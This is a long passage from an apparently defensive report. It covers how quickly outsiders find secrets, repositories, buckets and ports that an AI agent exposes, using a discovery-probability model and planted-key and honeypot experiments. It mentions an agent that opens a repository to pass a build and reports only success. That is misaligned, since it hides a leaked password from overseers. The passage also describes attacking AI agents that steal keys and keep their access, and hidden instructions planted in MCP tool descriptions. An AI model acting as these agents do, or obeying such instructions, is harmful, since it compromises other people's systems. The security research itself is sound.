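How long guessing takes depends almost entirely on the name. Combining 500 company names with 1,000 common endings, such as `-backup` or `-dev`, gives 500,000 names, which take 83 minutes to try at 100 guesses a second. A random name of 16 letters and digits has about 8 × 10^24 possibilities, and trying them all would take about 250 billion years even at a million guesses a second. APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) compared guessing with leaked links and found that visitors reached the decoy buckets by guessing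 names, not through the links.

A private bucket can be on a finder's list before an agent opens it. The reply to a request for a private bucket confirms that the name is in use, so the finder can save the name and try it again every day. When the agent makes the bucket public, the finder already has the name, and the delay before discovery is the time until the next check.

People can find new websites through public certificate logs. A website needs a certificate, a digital document that confirms its name, before browsers will open an encrypted connection without a warning. The organisations that issue certificates record new ones in public logs so that the owner of a domain can notice a certificate that somebody else obtained for it. Anyone else can read the new names there too, often soon after somebody sets up the site. An agent that puts a test version of an internal program at `billing-test.example.com`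 may therefore reveal it to people who have never heard of the company. They can also use such a name to look up an IPv6 address that no sweep would reach.

This channel has two large gaps. If an agent switches off the login check on an existing site, the site keeps its old certificate and nothing new appears in the logs. Some cloud services run all their customers' programs under one shared certificate, which doesn't list the individual names.

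People can also find exposed systems through search engines for connected devices, such as Shodan and Censys. These engines scan the internet, record which systems respond and let users search the results, for example for databases that don't require a password. A newly opened port appears in the results only after the engine has scanned it and updated its index, so scanning directly is a faster way to find it first. Once the port is indexed, searching is faster for everyone else, since it takes seconds and requires no scanning equipment. An entry can remain in the index after the owner has closed the port, and later users can take it as a sign that the address may be worth checking again.

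### The chance that somebody finds an exposure

Four quantities are enough for a rough model. C is the number of minutes from opening to closing, and d is the shortest delay before any finder can arrive. λ is the rate at which finders arrive after that delay, so the average further wait is 1/λ. p is the share of exposures of this kind that anyone is watching for.

Nobody can have found the exposure before d. For instance, a harvester that receives notice of a repository only after five minutes cannot access it if the owner has already made it private again.

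After d, the model assumes that a finder is equally likely to arrive in any minute. In a very short interval Δt, the chance of an arrival is λΔt, so the chance of no arrival is 1 − λΔt. For the exposure to go unnoticed until C, every interval between d and C has to pass without an arrival, and the chances multiply. As the intervals get shorter, the product approaches e^(−λ(C − d)). The chance that at least one finder arrives is one minus this, and it applies only to the share p of exposures for which somebody is watching:

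P(found) = p × (1 − e^(−λ(C − d))) if C > d

P(found) = 0 if C ≤ d

As an illustration, let d be 6 minutes, as in Codatus' experiment, and assume the average further wait is 4 minutes, so λ is 0.25 per minute. Both values of p in the table are also assumptions. If the setting is closed after 10 minutes and p = 1, then λ(C − d) = 0.25 × 4 = 1, and 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63.

| Closed after | P(found) if p = 1 | P(found) if p = 0.5 |
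|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 32% |
| 30 minutes | 99.8% | 49.9% |

Most of the risk arises within a few minutes. With p = 1, the chance that someone has found the opening passes 50% after 8.8 minutes and is close to its maximum by half an hour. Closing the opening after that does little to change whether anyone has found it, but still limits how many people have a copy. If λ counts all finders, not just the first, the expected number of visits is one by minute 10 and six by minute 30.

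A low p protects differently from a slow λ. Slow finders will come eventually, but an exposure of a kind nobody is looking for can stay open for a month without a visitor. The thieves in Unit 42's research missed keys that the researchers had encoded in Base64, a common way of rewriting data as plain letters and digits. The encoding is trivial to undo, so an owner shouldn't rely on p staying low.

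The formula also works for an open port, with d close to zero because a sweep can reach the port within a second of its opening. With ten machines that each take 48 minutes per sweep, λ is 10/48, or 0.21 per minute. For a port that closes after five minutes, the formula gives a 65% chance that a sweep finds it, close to the 67% from the direct calculation.

### Why revoking a secret ends the danger and hiding it doesn't

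For a secret, P(found) is only the chance that somebody has a copy when the owner hides it. To abuse the secret, an outsider must copy it before C and use it before R, when the owner revokes it. Hiding the secret therefore stops only new finders. Visits to Codatus' keys continued after the firm made the repositories private again.

If everyone who finds a secret tries it immediately, the same formula gives the chance of abuse, with the earlier of C and R in place of C. For the twenty minutes in the clinic example, the illustrative figures with p = 1 give a 97% chance that somebody would find and use the password. If the developer had revoked the password at 14:05 and left the repository public all night, that chance would have been zero, although strangers could still have read the code.

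When finders take their time, a late revocation helps as well, because it can make a copied password worthless before anyone has tried it.

Developers often try to fix a leak without revoking the key. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* examined more than 22,000 secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site, that still worked in autumn 2025. Where developers had tried to fix the leak, the vast majority had overwritten the file, deleted the repository or rewritten its history, none of which disables a key. The sample overstates how common this is because it excludes keys that had been revoked, but it shows that many people think they have fixed a leak while the key still works.

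After a developer rewrites a repository's history, the removed commits can also remain on GitHub itself, not only in cached pages and other people's clones. Developers can remove a faulty commit with a force push, an upload that replaces the repository's existing history. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov found that GitHub apparently keeps such commits indefinitely. A public archive of GitHub's events records force pushes, which let him look up the commits that developers had tried to remove. He earned $25,000 for the secrets he found, from companies that pay for reports of security flaws. Leon, in *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets*, counts tens of millions of removed commits that anyone can still read.

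### An agent that notices within a minute

If the agent in the clinic example had made the repository private again at 14:01, as soon as the build succeeded, the chance that anyone found it would be zero under the model with d at six minutes. Codatus' limited data are consistent with this, since no outsider used a key from the repositories that were public for only 60 seconds.

The zero chance depends entirely on d. If d were 30 seconds and the average further wait were still four minutes, the chance after one minute would be 12% with p = 1, or 19% for a port that ten machines sweep. The risk also adds up if an agent repeatedly opens a port for a minute and closes it. After ten such attempts on the port that ten machines sweep, the chance would be 88%.

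A quick reversal is therefore well worth making, but the agent's user should still replace any secret that was in the repository. If replacing a password costs $100 in working time and an intrusion costs $20,000 (both invented figures), replacement pays off once the chance of abuse exceeds 0.5%. Nobody knows d and p well enough to rule out a chance that high. Some data can't be replaced, and closing the repository early is the only protection for it.

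For this to work, the agent has to report what it did. If it opens the repository, closes it again and mentions only that the build now succeeds, nobody knows there is a password to revoke. Closing the repository also brings back the obstacle that led the agent to open it, so an agent whose only goal is a successful build would need an instruction or a check that treats public access as a fault even when the build succeeds.

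### What the formula leaves out

Targeted attackers don't fit the model. Somebody who wants a particular clinic's data may check its account every few seconds, and for that clinic p is 1 and d could be almost zero. In its 2018 notice, GitHub applied the five-minute delay only to the general public feed and said its other event feeds would continue in real time, so an attacker who followed a single organisation would not have had to wait.

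Some finders also wait before they act. A post at SANS, a security training organisation, describes planted keys that were tested only days later, though a crawler may have collected them much earlier. Keys on GitHub were tested within minutes. This delay also affects d, because Codatus measured when a key was first used, not when it was copied, so the shortest time to discovery could be less than six minutes. Such an experiment also can't detect a finder who copies a key and never tries it.

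The formula describes one exposure, but many agents may make the same mistake. If 1,000 agents each close an opening quickly enough to leave only a 1% chance of discovery, outsiders will find ten of the openings on average. A risk that one developer can reasonably ignore may therefore be a serious problem for the company that makes the agent.

The 1,000 openings may not be independent either. Agents that share a habit leave similar traces, such as the repository name `pr-assets` in Glow's test or the settings file in which Claude Code saved approved commands. A finder who learns the pattern can search for all of them. In that case p = 0.5 may mean an even chance that finders are looking for all of the openings or for none, rather than that they are looking for half. Once somebody publishes the pattern, p moves towards 1 for every agent that still has the habit.

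## Experiments with keys leaked on purpose

A planted key has no rightful user, so every use of it must come from somebody who found it. Most researchers choose AWS keys for these experiments. Thieves want these keys because they can use them to start powerful servers at the owner's expense. AWS can also log the requests made with each key.

### How a planted key works

An AWS access key consists of an identifier and a secret, and a program needs both to send requests. *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?* (Pack, 2024) used ready-made decoys called canary tokens. Each token looks exactly like the file where a developer would store a real key. It can connect to AWS but can do nothing else. When somebody tries to use it, its owner receives an alert with details such as that person's internet address and the software that sent the request.

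Many who find a leaked key begin by sending AWS a request called GetCallerIdentity, which returns the account and user the key belongs to. AWS responds even if that user has no permissions, so the finder learns at once whether the key works, and the researcher can see when it was first used. The request doesn't read or change any of the owner's data.

A key with no permissions is safe to publish, but an attacker soon notices that it can't do anything. Some researchers therefore give the key real permissions in an account they built for the experiment. They see much more of the attack this way, but they have to stop it before it costs them a lot of money.

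Rami McCarthy, who writes at ramimac.me, lists eleven published experiments of this kind from 2020 to 2024, most of them on GitHub. Published experiments probably overrepresent fast and dramatic results, because people are less likely to write about a key that nobody tried to use.

### Seventy-five repositories on a timer

Codatus published the experiment closest to the clinic example in June 2026. The firm put a live AWS key in each of 75 throwaway private repositories, then made 15 repositories public for each of five periods, ranging from 60 seconds to 12 hours. As in the clinic example, the secret was already in the repository when the setting changed. In most other experiments, the researchers uploaded a key to a place that was public from the start.

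Outsiders first used a key after six minutes, and most first visits came at around minute eight. They used the keys 139 times in total, always for one of three operations.

| Visitor | Uses | Repositories | What the visitor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation with two addresses at the hosting company OVH | 126 | 32 | Checked that the keys worked, again and again for a day |
| One machine running TruffleHog, a free secret scanner | 8 | 8 | Checked each key once |
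| One machine using AWS's toolkit for Python | 5 | 2 | Listed the account's servers and database tables |

Of the 139 uses, 38 came after the repository was private again. Only the five uses in the last row did more than check whether a key was valid, and they involved two of the 75 repositories.

Codatus writes that after six minutes "the internet is reading it", but its own log shows only three operations using keys. Two more scanning services, GitGuardian and one called leakscanner, emailed warnings to the owner. Three operations are enough to make an exposure dangerous, but with so few, the timing depends heavily on how one harvester runs, and the results might differ in a month when its operator had switched it off.

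The three operations used keys from between 32 and 42 repositories, depending on how far they overlapped, so at least 33 keys went unused. Fifteen of those were in the repositories that were public for one minute, and the other 18 or more were in repositories that were public for longer. Some of the latter may have closed before anyone checked them, the harvesters may have missed some keys, or their operators may have recognised some as decoys. So p in the discovery formula may well have been below 1, even for a plaintext AWS key on GitHub.

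None of the fifteen one-minute repositories was discovered, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If each had had an 18% chance of discovery, all fifteen would still have gone undiscovered about one time in twenty. The experiment makes near-certain discovery within a minute very unlikely, but it is compatible with a chance of one in ten.

Codatus has a commercial interest in the subject. It is building a monitor that alerts owners when a repository's settings change, and it plans to charge $99 a month. Some readers complained that the article was an advertisement. In *We made 75 private repos public on a timer*, its author, peternovakdev, acknowledged the product and stood by the method and the numbers. The author had expected even 60 seconds to be enough for somebody to find the keys, and it counts in the result's favour that it was milder than expected. Still, a six-minute gap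 suits a seller of alerts better than a one-minute gap, because it leaves time for an alert to be useful.

### Why other experiments give other times

In a 2020 experiment, Comparitech leaked a key on GitHub and recorded the first abuse after one minute. Within four minutes of the leak, the attacker had collected information about the account's servers, users and permissions. The researchers then leaked the key of a second user with different permissions. In the first minute, more than 1,000 requests to start servers arrived, all for the largest machines available. Comparitech counted 547 internet addresses but attributes them to proxies, which pass on other people's traffic, so the number of attackers could be far smaller.

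In 2023 Unit 42 went further and let thieves use the keys it leaked. Its researchers built AWS accounts that an intruder could fully take over and put the keys in copies of ordinary public repositories. The operation that found the keys sent more than 400 requests in seven minutes, surveyed one AWS region after another and started large servers to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. Between 30 August and 6 October, Unit 42 also counted 474 separate miners in the mining pool that received the proceeds. It believes most were servers running in other victims' accounts.

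Part of the difference between one minute and six may come from how the key became public. Comparitech and Unit 42 uploaded keys to public repositories, while GitHub may have been slower to announce or index the repositories that Codatus switched to public. The experiments also took place years apart, so this explanation is only plausible. If it is right, one or two minutes would be a safer assumption than six for an agent that commits a password to a repository that is already public, as happened with Claude Code's files of approved commands.

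The site where a key is leaked matters even more. In 2024, Clutch Security, which sells protection for machine credentials, planted AWS keys on code-hosting sites, package registries, snippet sites and developer forums. According to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), attackers tended to find and exploit the keys within a few minutes on GitHub and Docker Hub, a registry for packaged programs. They took several hours on PyPI, the registry for Python software.

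Idan Ben Ari of Cybenari ran a similar test and got a different order. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* gives his fastest times, and the newsletter tl;dr sec adds the two sites where nobody used a key. Truffle Security ran a smaller comparison in its 2026 study, with canary tokens in one public repository on each of three sites.

| Where the key was | First use in Cybenari's test | Results elsewhere |
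|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 119 seconds | Several hours (Clutch) |
| GitHub | 127 seconds | A few minutes (Clutch); 43 uses in the first hour (Truffle Security) |
| A web server | 47 hours | Three days (Pack) |
| Docker Hub | 6.9 days | A few minutes (Clutch) |
| GitLab | Never | None in a week (McCarthy); 2 uses in the first hour (Truffle Security) |
| Bitbucket | Never | None in 48 hours (Truffle Security) |

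In every test, keys leaked on GitHub were found within minutes. The two results for Docker Hub differ by almost a week, which is hard to explain by chance, and the firms probably placed their keys differently. A result for a less popular site is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the next key leaked there will be found. The fastest discovery in Cybenari's test took under a minute and was on npm, the registry where Lakera found Claude Code's settings file inside published packages.

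Truffle Security explains its ranking by how easily a program can follow new uploads. GitHub streams them. GitLab lets a program sort projects by latest activity, which takes more work, and Bitbucket has no such option. This agrees with McCarthy's guess about why nobody touched his GitLab key in 2024. The two uses Truffle Security saw within an hour suggest that GitLab now has at least some watchers, so an owner shouldn't count on a leaked key going unnoticed there.

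**The type of key** probably also affects the times, but these experiments can't measure by how much because nearly all of them used AWS keys. An AWS key has a recognisable format, and a finder can check it with one request and use it to earn money from cryptocurrency mining the same day. The clinic's database password has no fixed format, so a harvester built for AWS keys would miss it, and it is useless without the database's address. Finders may therefore take longer to exploit such passwords, and the AWS times are closer to a worst case than to an average for all secrets.

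The experiments also differ in what counts as "abuse". Truffle Security measured the time until somebody validated a key. The first attack Comparitech recorded went on to survey the account, and the thieves Unit 42 observed started servers. Counting only exploration as abuse would reduce the Codatus run's total from 139 cases to five.

A validity check counts as a key's first use when measuring time to first use, but it does no damage and may not be hostile. Pack put a key on GitHub in a repository whose name marked it as a test, and he received so many alerts that he turned them off. Almost all of them came from a single company. Security firms check leaked keys to warn the owners, but a thief collecting working keys for later would send the same request. The harvester in the Codatus run, which rechecked its keys for a day, could belong to a security firm or a thief.

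In its own announcement, as relayed by Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds*, Clutch makes stronger claims. It says that attackers exploited secrets on busy sites within seconds, and that they compromised keys at the same rate even when Clutch rotated them every hour. Clutch presents this as a failure of rotation, but it leaked each new key too, so the result shows only that hourly rotation is too slow to protect a key that keeps leaking.

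### The race with automatic quarantine

GitHub scans public repositories for secrets and reports any AWS key it finds to Amazon. Amazon then attaches a quarantine policy to the user whose key leaked. The policy forbids a list of actions, and AWS created its first version in August 2020.

Quarantine can take effect before thieves use a key uploaded to GitHub. In Unit 42's experiment, the quarantine policy was in place within two minutes of the leak, and the thieves made their first request just under four minutes after that. Unit 42 says the policy would have stopped the attack. The researchers had to keep replacing the policy with the original permissions to see any mining.

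In McCarthy's GitLab test, the response to a leaked key depended on GitLab's settings. Neither GitLab nor AWS reacted to his key in the first week, because GitLab's secret detection was off by default and its automatic response required the most expensive plan. He then switched both on and published a key again. AWS attached the quarantine 22 seconds later, and he received an email five seconds after that.

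In the Codatus run, quarantine took between 4.5 and 9 hours. Most first visitors came after about eight minutes, so they had more than four hours with an unrestricted key. The delay is probably again due to the difference between uploading a file and changing a setting. GitHub can check a new upload as it arrives, but when a repository becomes public, GitHub has to scan everything already in it and may treat that as less urgent. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the delay may also have grown since 2023. The Codatus figure is the one to use in planning for an agent that makes a private repository public, and with a delay that long, the automatic protection will usually come too late.

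AWS quarantined the keys in the one-minute repositories hours after Codatus had made those repositories private. An owner who didn't know that a repository had been public might first learn of it from an AWS message.

AWS publishes the full policy, which it last edited in March 2026. It contains just under a hundred entries. A quarantined user can't start servers, create users or keys, change permissions, run Amazon's hosted language models, or list, read and delete files in storage buckets. AWS says the policy is meant to limit fraudulent charges without affecting the customer's existing resources.

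The policy blocks only the actions on its list, so the key still works for everything else. The list includes none of the requests that Codatus recorded, so checking a key, listing servers and listing database tables all remain possible. It also omits actions in Amazon's main database services, so a key that could read patient records in one of them before the quarantine can still read them afterwards. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* also describes a long list of damaging actions that quarantine permits.

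AWS extends the policy from time to time. *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Clark, 2024) reports that AWS added about 29 actions in October 2024. AWS can't block everything without breaking the programs that legitimately use the same key, and it can't tell which requests those programs need.

Quarantine also has gaps that a longer list wouldn't close. It applies only to the user whose key leaked, so it doesn't restrict a second user that an intruder created beforehand. It can't restrict a root key, which has full control of the account. It also prevents the quarantined user from deleting or deactivating access keys, so the owner has to revoke the leaked one while signed in as somebody else.

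Many owners leave leaked keys active even after AWS warns them. In August 2026, Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* examined 7,590 AWS users whose leaked keys still worked, and AWS had quarantined 929 of them. For 112 of these, AWS had applied a version of its quarantine policy that it stopped using in 2023, so the keys had remained valid for about three years or more after the warning.

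Many other secrets have no equivalent protection. If the clinic runs its own database, GitHub has no provider to notify, and the password works until the clinic changes it. Owners can automate the response for some kinds of secret. Truffle Security demonstrated a check that revoked a GitHub access token 12 seconds after somebody uploaded it, faster than any harvester the company had observed. Unlike a quarantine, revocation makes the token completely invalid, but it also stops every program that relied on it.

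### When the finder is an AI agent

The thieves in Unit 42's experiment missed keys in a simple encoding, so they seem to have searched for text that looks like an AWS key. In GitGuardian's test from late 2026, an AI agent, which can read a repository more as a programmer would, found eight of nine planted credentials.

According to GitGuardian's account in Help Net Security, the agent ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI-driven penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), and had no dedicated secret scanner. The researchers had placed the credentials in configuration files, earlier versions and side branches (parallel lines of work in a project). Some prompts asked the agent to find exposed secrets, while others asked only for a security assessment of the repository. The agent began looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention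 them.

These seconds can't be compared with Codatus' minutes, because they are counted from when the agent started work on a repository the researchers had chosen for it. Harvesters on GitHub spent most of their time finding the repository. The test measures how much an agent finds in a repository it has already been given.

This matters most for secrets without a recognisable format. An agent that reads the surrounding code could recognise a string as a password and work out which database it opens, so owners have less reason to hope that finders will overlook it. But running a language model over every newly public repository costs far more than searching for a pattern, so for now attackers may prefer to use agents on organisations they have already chosen. No planted-key experiment has yet shown how many of the routine visitors are agents.

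A simulated repository with nine credentials is easier to search than a large company's code. The model also declined to use the credentials, so the test measured only whether it could find them. That refusal is weak protection, since the attacking agent in the case Microsoft disclosed signed in with the secret it found.

### Valuable accounts and patient finders

A planted key belongs to an account with nothing in it. The five exploratory requests in the Codatus run listed servers and database tables, but it is unknown what the visitor would have done with a table of patient records. Thieves used Unit 42's more convincing accounts to mine cryptocurrency, which is just as profitable in an account that holds no data. Someone who recognised an account as a hospital's or a bank's might quietly copy the data or sell the access, and experiments with empty accounts can't show how often that happens.

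People who look for leaked keys can also learn to avoid decoys. Truffle Security notes that some scanners recognise AWS canary tokens and leave them alone. The thieves Unit 42 studied apparently kept a blocklist of AWS accounts that leaked keys too often, which they could check because a key can be traced to its account without being used. After one of its own accounts ended up on the list, Unit 42 created a new account for each round. An experiment that leaks many keys from one account may lose the most careful thieves after the first few keys, and so record fewer hostile uses than a real leak would attract.

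Finders who copy a key and wait to use it are even harder to count. Emails in the Codatus run showed that GitGuardian had found the keys in nine repositories, but Codatus couldn't tie any of the 139 uses to GitGuardian. Some readers therefore leave no trace in the key's log, and a thief could have read the same files without leaving one either. McCarthy watched his GitLab key for a week, which is too short to catch anyone who tests keys once a month.

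A commenter in the discussion of the Codatus run asked whether anyone would have noticed a repository that contained only a Snake game. The author answered that someone has to watch for newly public repositories before using a key from one. But a program can watch for them and discard any that contain no secrets. Researchers would need a record of downloads to learn whether anybody copies the code itself, and a planted key doesn't provide one.

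## Experiments with open buckets and services

Unlike planted keys, decoy buckets and servers can provide a record of downloads. The researcher owns the storage or machine, so its log shows each request, including those from people who look around, copy something and never come back.

Such a log mixes events that differ greatly in seriousness. In a scan, a program checks whether anything exists at an address or under a name. In a visit, someone then looks at what is there, for example by listing the files in a bucket. A download copies a file. Abuse means using the copied material, such as logging in with a password from the file, or using the open system itself to run programs or change data. There can be billions of scans without any data being taken. A published time therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these events it was measured to.

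### Buckets named after companies

Researchers at UC San Diego and UC Los Angeles followed visitors through all these stages in buckets on Amazon's S3. They presented the work in 2024 at EuroS&P, a European security conference, and summarised it for APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. In a pilot they created more than 100 public buckets. Some had random names that nobody could guess, such as `q81osr2ba5wnid4g`, and the researchers leaked links to them. Others had names built from cryptocurrency terms or from companies such as Tesla and Walmart, and were not linked anywhere. Visitors guessed names rather than following links, and the buckets with company names drew visits from the most IP addresses per day.

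Each bucket held bait files named to look like private login keys, mail folders and backups of Google accounts. One file was a client list with invented names, home addresses and social security numbers.

The pilot's log contains 6,567 internet addresses, of which more than 700 (about 11%) tried to download a file. The most popular file was the client list, which 88 addresses (1.3% of the total) downloaded 160 times. A news report could truthfully have given either 6,567 visitors or 88 addresses that took personal data, but the second figure is the one that would matter to people on a real client list.

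Visitors from more than 100 addresses also uploaded files to the buckets, 206 in all. The researchers checked the files by hand and identified four distinct ones with malicious content. Only two files were warnings to the owner that the bucket was public. If an owner makes the bucket private again, these files stay in it, and a colleague who trusts the company's storage may open one.

### Which addresses belong together

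One person can use many addresses, for instance through a VPN, a service that forwards traffic under its own address. In the pilot, the researchers couldn't tell whether visits from many addresses came from one person or many, so in the second study they put a marker in the names of the bait files and changed it every hour.

In an invented example, a file is called `chargeback-a` from 13:00 to 14:00 and `chargeback-b` from 14:00 to 15:00. At 13:40 address X lists the bucket's files, and no other address does so between 13:00 and 14:00. At 16:10 address Y, which has never listed the files, requests `chargeback-a`. The request fails because the file no longer has that name, but only X had seen the old name, so X and Y must be the same actor or work together. A successful request is the same kind of evidence if Y uses the current name without having listed the files.

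The researchers also changed the password inside one bait document every hour. They could then match a login attempt from one address to the address that had downloaded the document while it contained that password. They could also distinguish people who had read the document from the many programs that guess common passwords on any server with remote login.

By this method, 94.6% of actors used only one address. The most elaborate actor used 45, some of them belonging to VPNs or to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The true share is probably somewhat lower than 94.6%. An actor who does everything from one address and returns a week later from another looks like two actors, because neither visit depends on a name the actor learned during the other.

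### Eight actors who tried the password

The buckets in the second study were named after Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue. Buckets named after firms with a vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites anyone to report security flaws, drew more traffic than the others, probably because people who hunt for flaws look hardest where reports are welcome and sometimes paid for.

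The bait document gave a username, a password and a server address, and said the server held the key to the bucket's encrypted files. The server was another honeypot. According to the document, the login belonged to an outside contractor, so even a visitor with permission to test the named company had no permission to log in. The document also told readers to add their own three-digit token to the password, but nobody had such a token and no combination would have worked.

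Over six months, 182 addresses downloaded the document and eight actors tried the login. Three of the actors each tried all 1,000 possible tokens, which accounted for nearly all of the more than 3,000 attempts. The other five tried at most eight passwords each.

One of the eight found a bucket with a financial institution's name, downloaded the document and tried the login, all within three minutes. Its two addresses belonged to a company that sells penetration testing and monitoring of exposed systems. It left out the token, so a program may have copied the login from the document without anyone reading the instructions. The researchers still considered the attempt unethical. One of the three persistent actors took 24 hours over the same steps and had clearly understood the token. This slower actor looks much more like a thief. There is only one case of each, so neither time can be taken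 as typical.

The token tested whether a person had read the document. It would be a weaker test in late 2026, because a language model can follow the same instruction.

Both times are measured from when the actor reached the bucket, not from when the researchers opened it. For an agent that makes a bucket public for twenty minutes, the frequency of downloads is more useful. The 182 addresses over six months average about one a day across all the decoys. If the study had only 50 buckets (a deliberately low guess) and all were equally popular, the chance of a download from a given bucket during any twenty minutes would be about one in 3,600. The chance would be higher for a bucket with a famous name or one already on a finder's list. Even so, a briefly open bucket seems far safer than a briefly public GitHub repository, where outsiders tried planted keys within minutes.

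Amazon blocks some of the guessing with an AWS system called Sonaris, which recognises and restricts unauthorised searches for buckets. AWS reports that Sonaris denied 27 billion attempts to find public buckets in twelve months, or about 860 a second. The figure doesn't show how many people were guessing or how many open buckets they found. The study may date from around 2022, since one of its decoy directories had that year in its name, so people who guess names today may face more filtering than the study's visitors did.

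### How soon outsiders attack a new server

For ports and services, AWS has a network of decoys called MadPot. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes its tens of thousands of sensors, which imitate commonly attacked systems and record almost two billion interactions with attackers a day.

In an older post, AWS reported that scans find a new sensor within about 90 seconds, and that attempts to exploit it begin in about three minutes. The 90-second figure is plausible, since about thirty machines, each continuously scanning the internet for the same port, would produce roughly that wait. Both figures are for new sensors in general and don't separate remote logins from databases, which may differ a good deal.

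A review of twelve months of MadPot data, which AWS published in December 2026, seems to contradict the older post. Computertrends reports that the median time to "first contact" with a new sensor fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and that the fastest contact came after 87 seconds. "First contact" can't mean any scan, because half of new sensors in 2024 would then have gone unscanned for most of a day. That would conflict with the 90-second figure and with the fact that one machine can scan every address in under an hour.

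Other outlets describe the 107-minute figure differently. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) gives it as the median time until a new AI decoy receives its first attack. In *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*, 林 (2026) gives it as the time until a new decoy receives an attack on a flaw in AI software. On 林's reading, the numbers are consistent, because programs that scan every address arrive within a minute or two and programs that attack a particular AI product arrive later.

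In the simple model of discovery, with no minimum delay, a median of 107 minutes gives a 12% chance of such an attack within twenty minutes, and the 2024 median gives 1.2%. Both figures are for sensors that have just gone online and for attacks that need a flaw in the software. A server that had been online for years before an agent opened a port on it may already be on scanners' lists, which would shorten the wait. An outsider doesn't need a software flaw if the agent has switched off the login check.

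AWS counted about 680,000 attacks on known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Clubic, while attacks on everything else that MadPot imitates rose by 80%. AFP's *Cyberattaques* points out that these figures measure attempts, not damage. They also don't measure the number of attackers, since a few can make many attempts, as the three actors did with their 3,000 logins. The count could also have grown because AWS set up more decoys imitating AI software. More decoys alone wouldn't shorten the median wait, so its fall to 107 minutes is a stronger sign that attackers have become quicker.

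Results also depend on where a decoy is hosted. AWS compared sensors with and without the protection of Sonaris, and in September 2024 the protected group received 83% fewer abuse attempts. AWS has an interest in a good result, but even if the effect were half as large, a discovery time measured at one cloud provider could not be applied to another, or to a server in a clinic's basement.

### From the visit to the abuse

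Researchers can use decoy servers that hand out fake keys to time the theft of a key separately from its use. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six rented Google Cloud machines that worked through a group of decoy web servers over six days and stole 53 planted AWS keys. They tried each key within ten seconds of stealing it, on the cheapest model in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models. In earlier tests, keys left on web servers went unused for two or three days. If whoever took those keys used them as quickly, nearly all of that delay was the time it took to find the server.

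The targets in the AWS review explain the interest in Bedrock. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) lists servers on which companies run their own language models, gateways that pass requests to models, and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. These systems can hold cloud credentials and they provide computing power, so an intruder can steal keys or run models at the owner's expense.

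One of AWS's decoys posed as an MCP server, with one tool that returned cloud keys and another that ran commands. Computertrends reports that a visitor requested the list of tools and correctly used the one that returned keys within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. It tested the fake keys within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection by remote login. In 12.7 minutes it took 94 actions with no syntax errors. It scheduled tasks to preserve its access, mapped storage buckets and user accounts, asked for a Bedrock key, and tried five ways of moving the synthetic data out, changing its method after each failure.

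AWS believes, with moderate confidence, that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent. The tools existed only on the decoy, so a script written in advance couldn't have included the right calls, and a person would have needed hours to understand them and would probably have mistyped something. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the previous one. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed its approach. This is convincing evidence that a language model carried out the actions, but less convincing evidence that it was autonomous, since half a minute is long enough for a person to type an instruction.

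If such an agent had arrived at the start of a twenty-minute exposure like the clinic's, it would have finished seven minutes before the exposure ended.

Some intruders used the decoys against other people. Clubic reports that one used a decoy to run a team of AI agents that guessed passwords, searched for open ports and shared their findings in a chat channel. In August 2026 another intruder tried to write false tool descriptions into a decoy MCP server. The descriptions contained hidden instructions for any agent that connected, such as to send its credentials to an outside server. AWS thinks this was only a trial, because the intruder never registered the descriptions and later deleted the files. On a real server, the descriptions would have endangered everyone who connected later, much like the malicious files in the buckets.

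The times in these accounts look comparable until one sets out what each of them measured.

| Time | Clock starts | Clock stops | Event that stops it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 seconds | A new decoy goes online | Somebody notices it | Scan | AWS |
| 107 minutes (median) | A new decoy goes online | First attack on its AI software | Attempted abuse | Clubic |
| Under 3 minutes | One actor finds a bucket | The actor tries the login | Attempted abuse | APNIC |
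| Under 10 seconds | A visitor steals a key | The visitor tries the key | Attempted abuse | hrbrmstr |
| 12.7 minutes | An agent starts on a decoy | The agent's 94th action | Abuse | Computertrends |

Only times measured from when a decoy goes online help an owner judge how long an opening might go unnoticed. The other measurements show how little time is left once somebody has found the opening.

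### Agents that sent their notes to a decoy

Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* relays Amazon's November 2026 account of an attack on other people's systems, which Amazon had seen through its decoys. The agents ran on ARTEX, the penetration-testing framework from GitGuardian's experiment. From 3 October they searched the internet for exposed AI applications, such as the gateway LiteLLM and the AI program builder Dify. They extracted access keys from these applications, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. They used the pool to pay for the language models they ran on.

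Some of Amazon's decoys imitated services that let programs use a language model, and the agents sent requests to them. A language model usually keeps no memory between requests, so a program has to send the record of its work each time. Amazon therefore received the agents' instructions and notes. In one campaign, the operators had told the agents to go through a fixed sequence of countries, prefer companies' production systems to personal projects, and grade every stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to.

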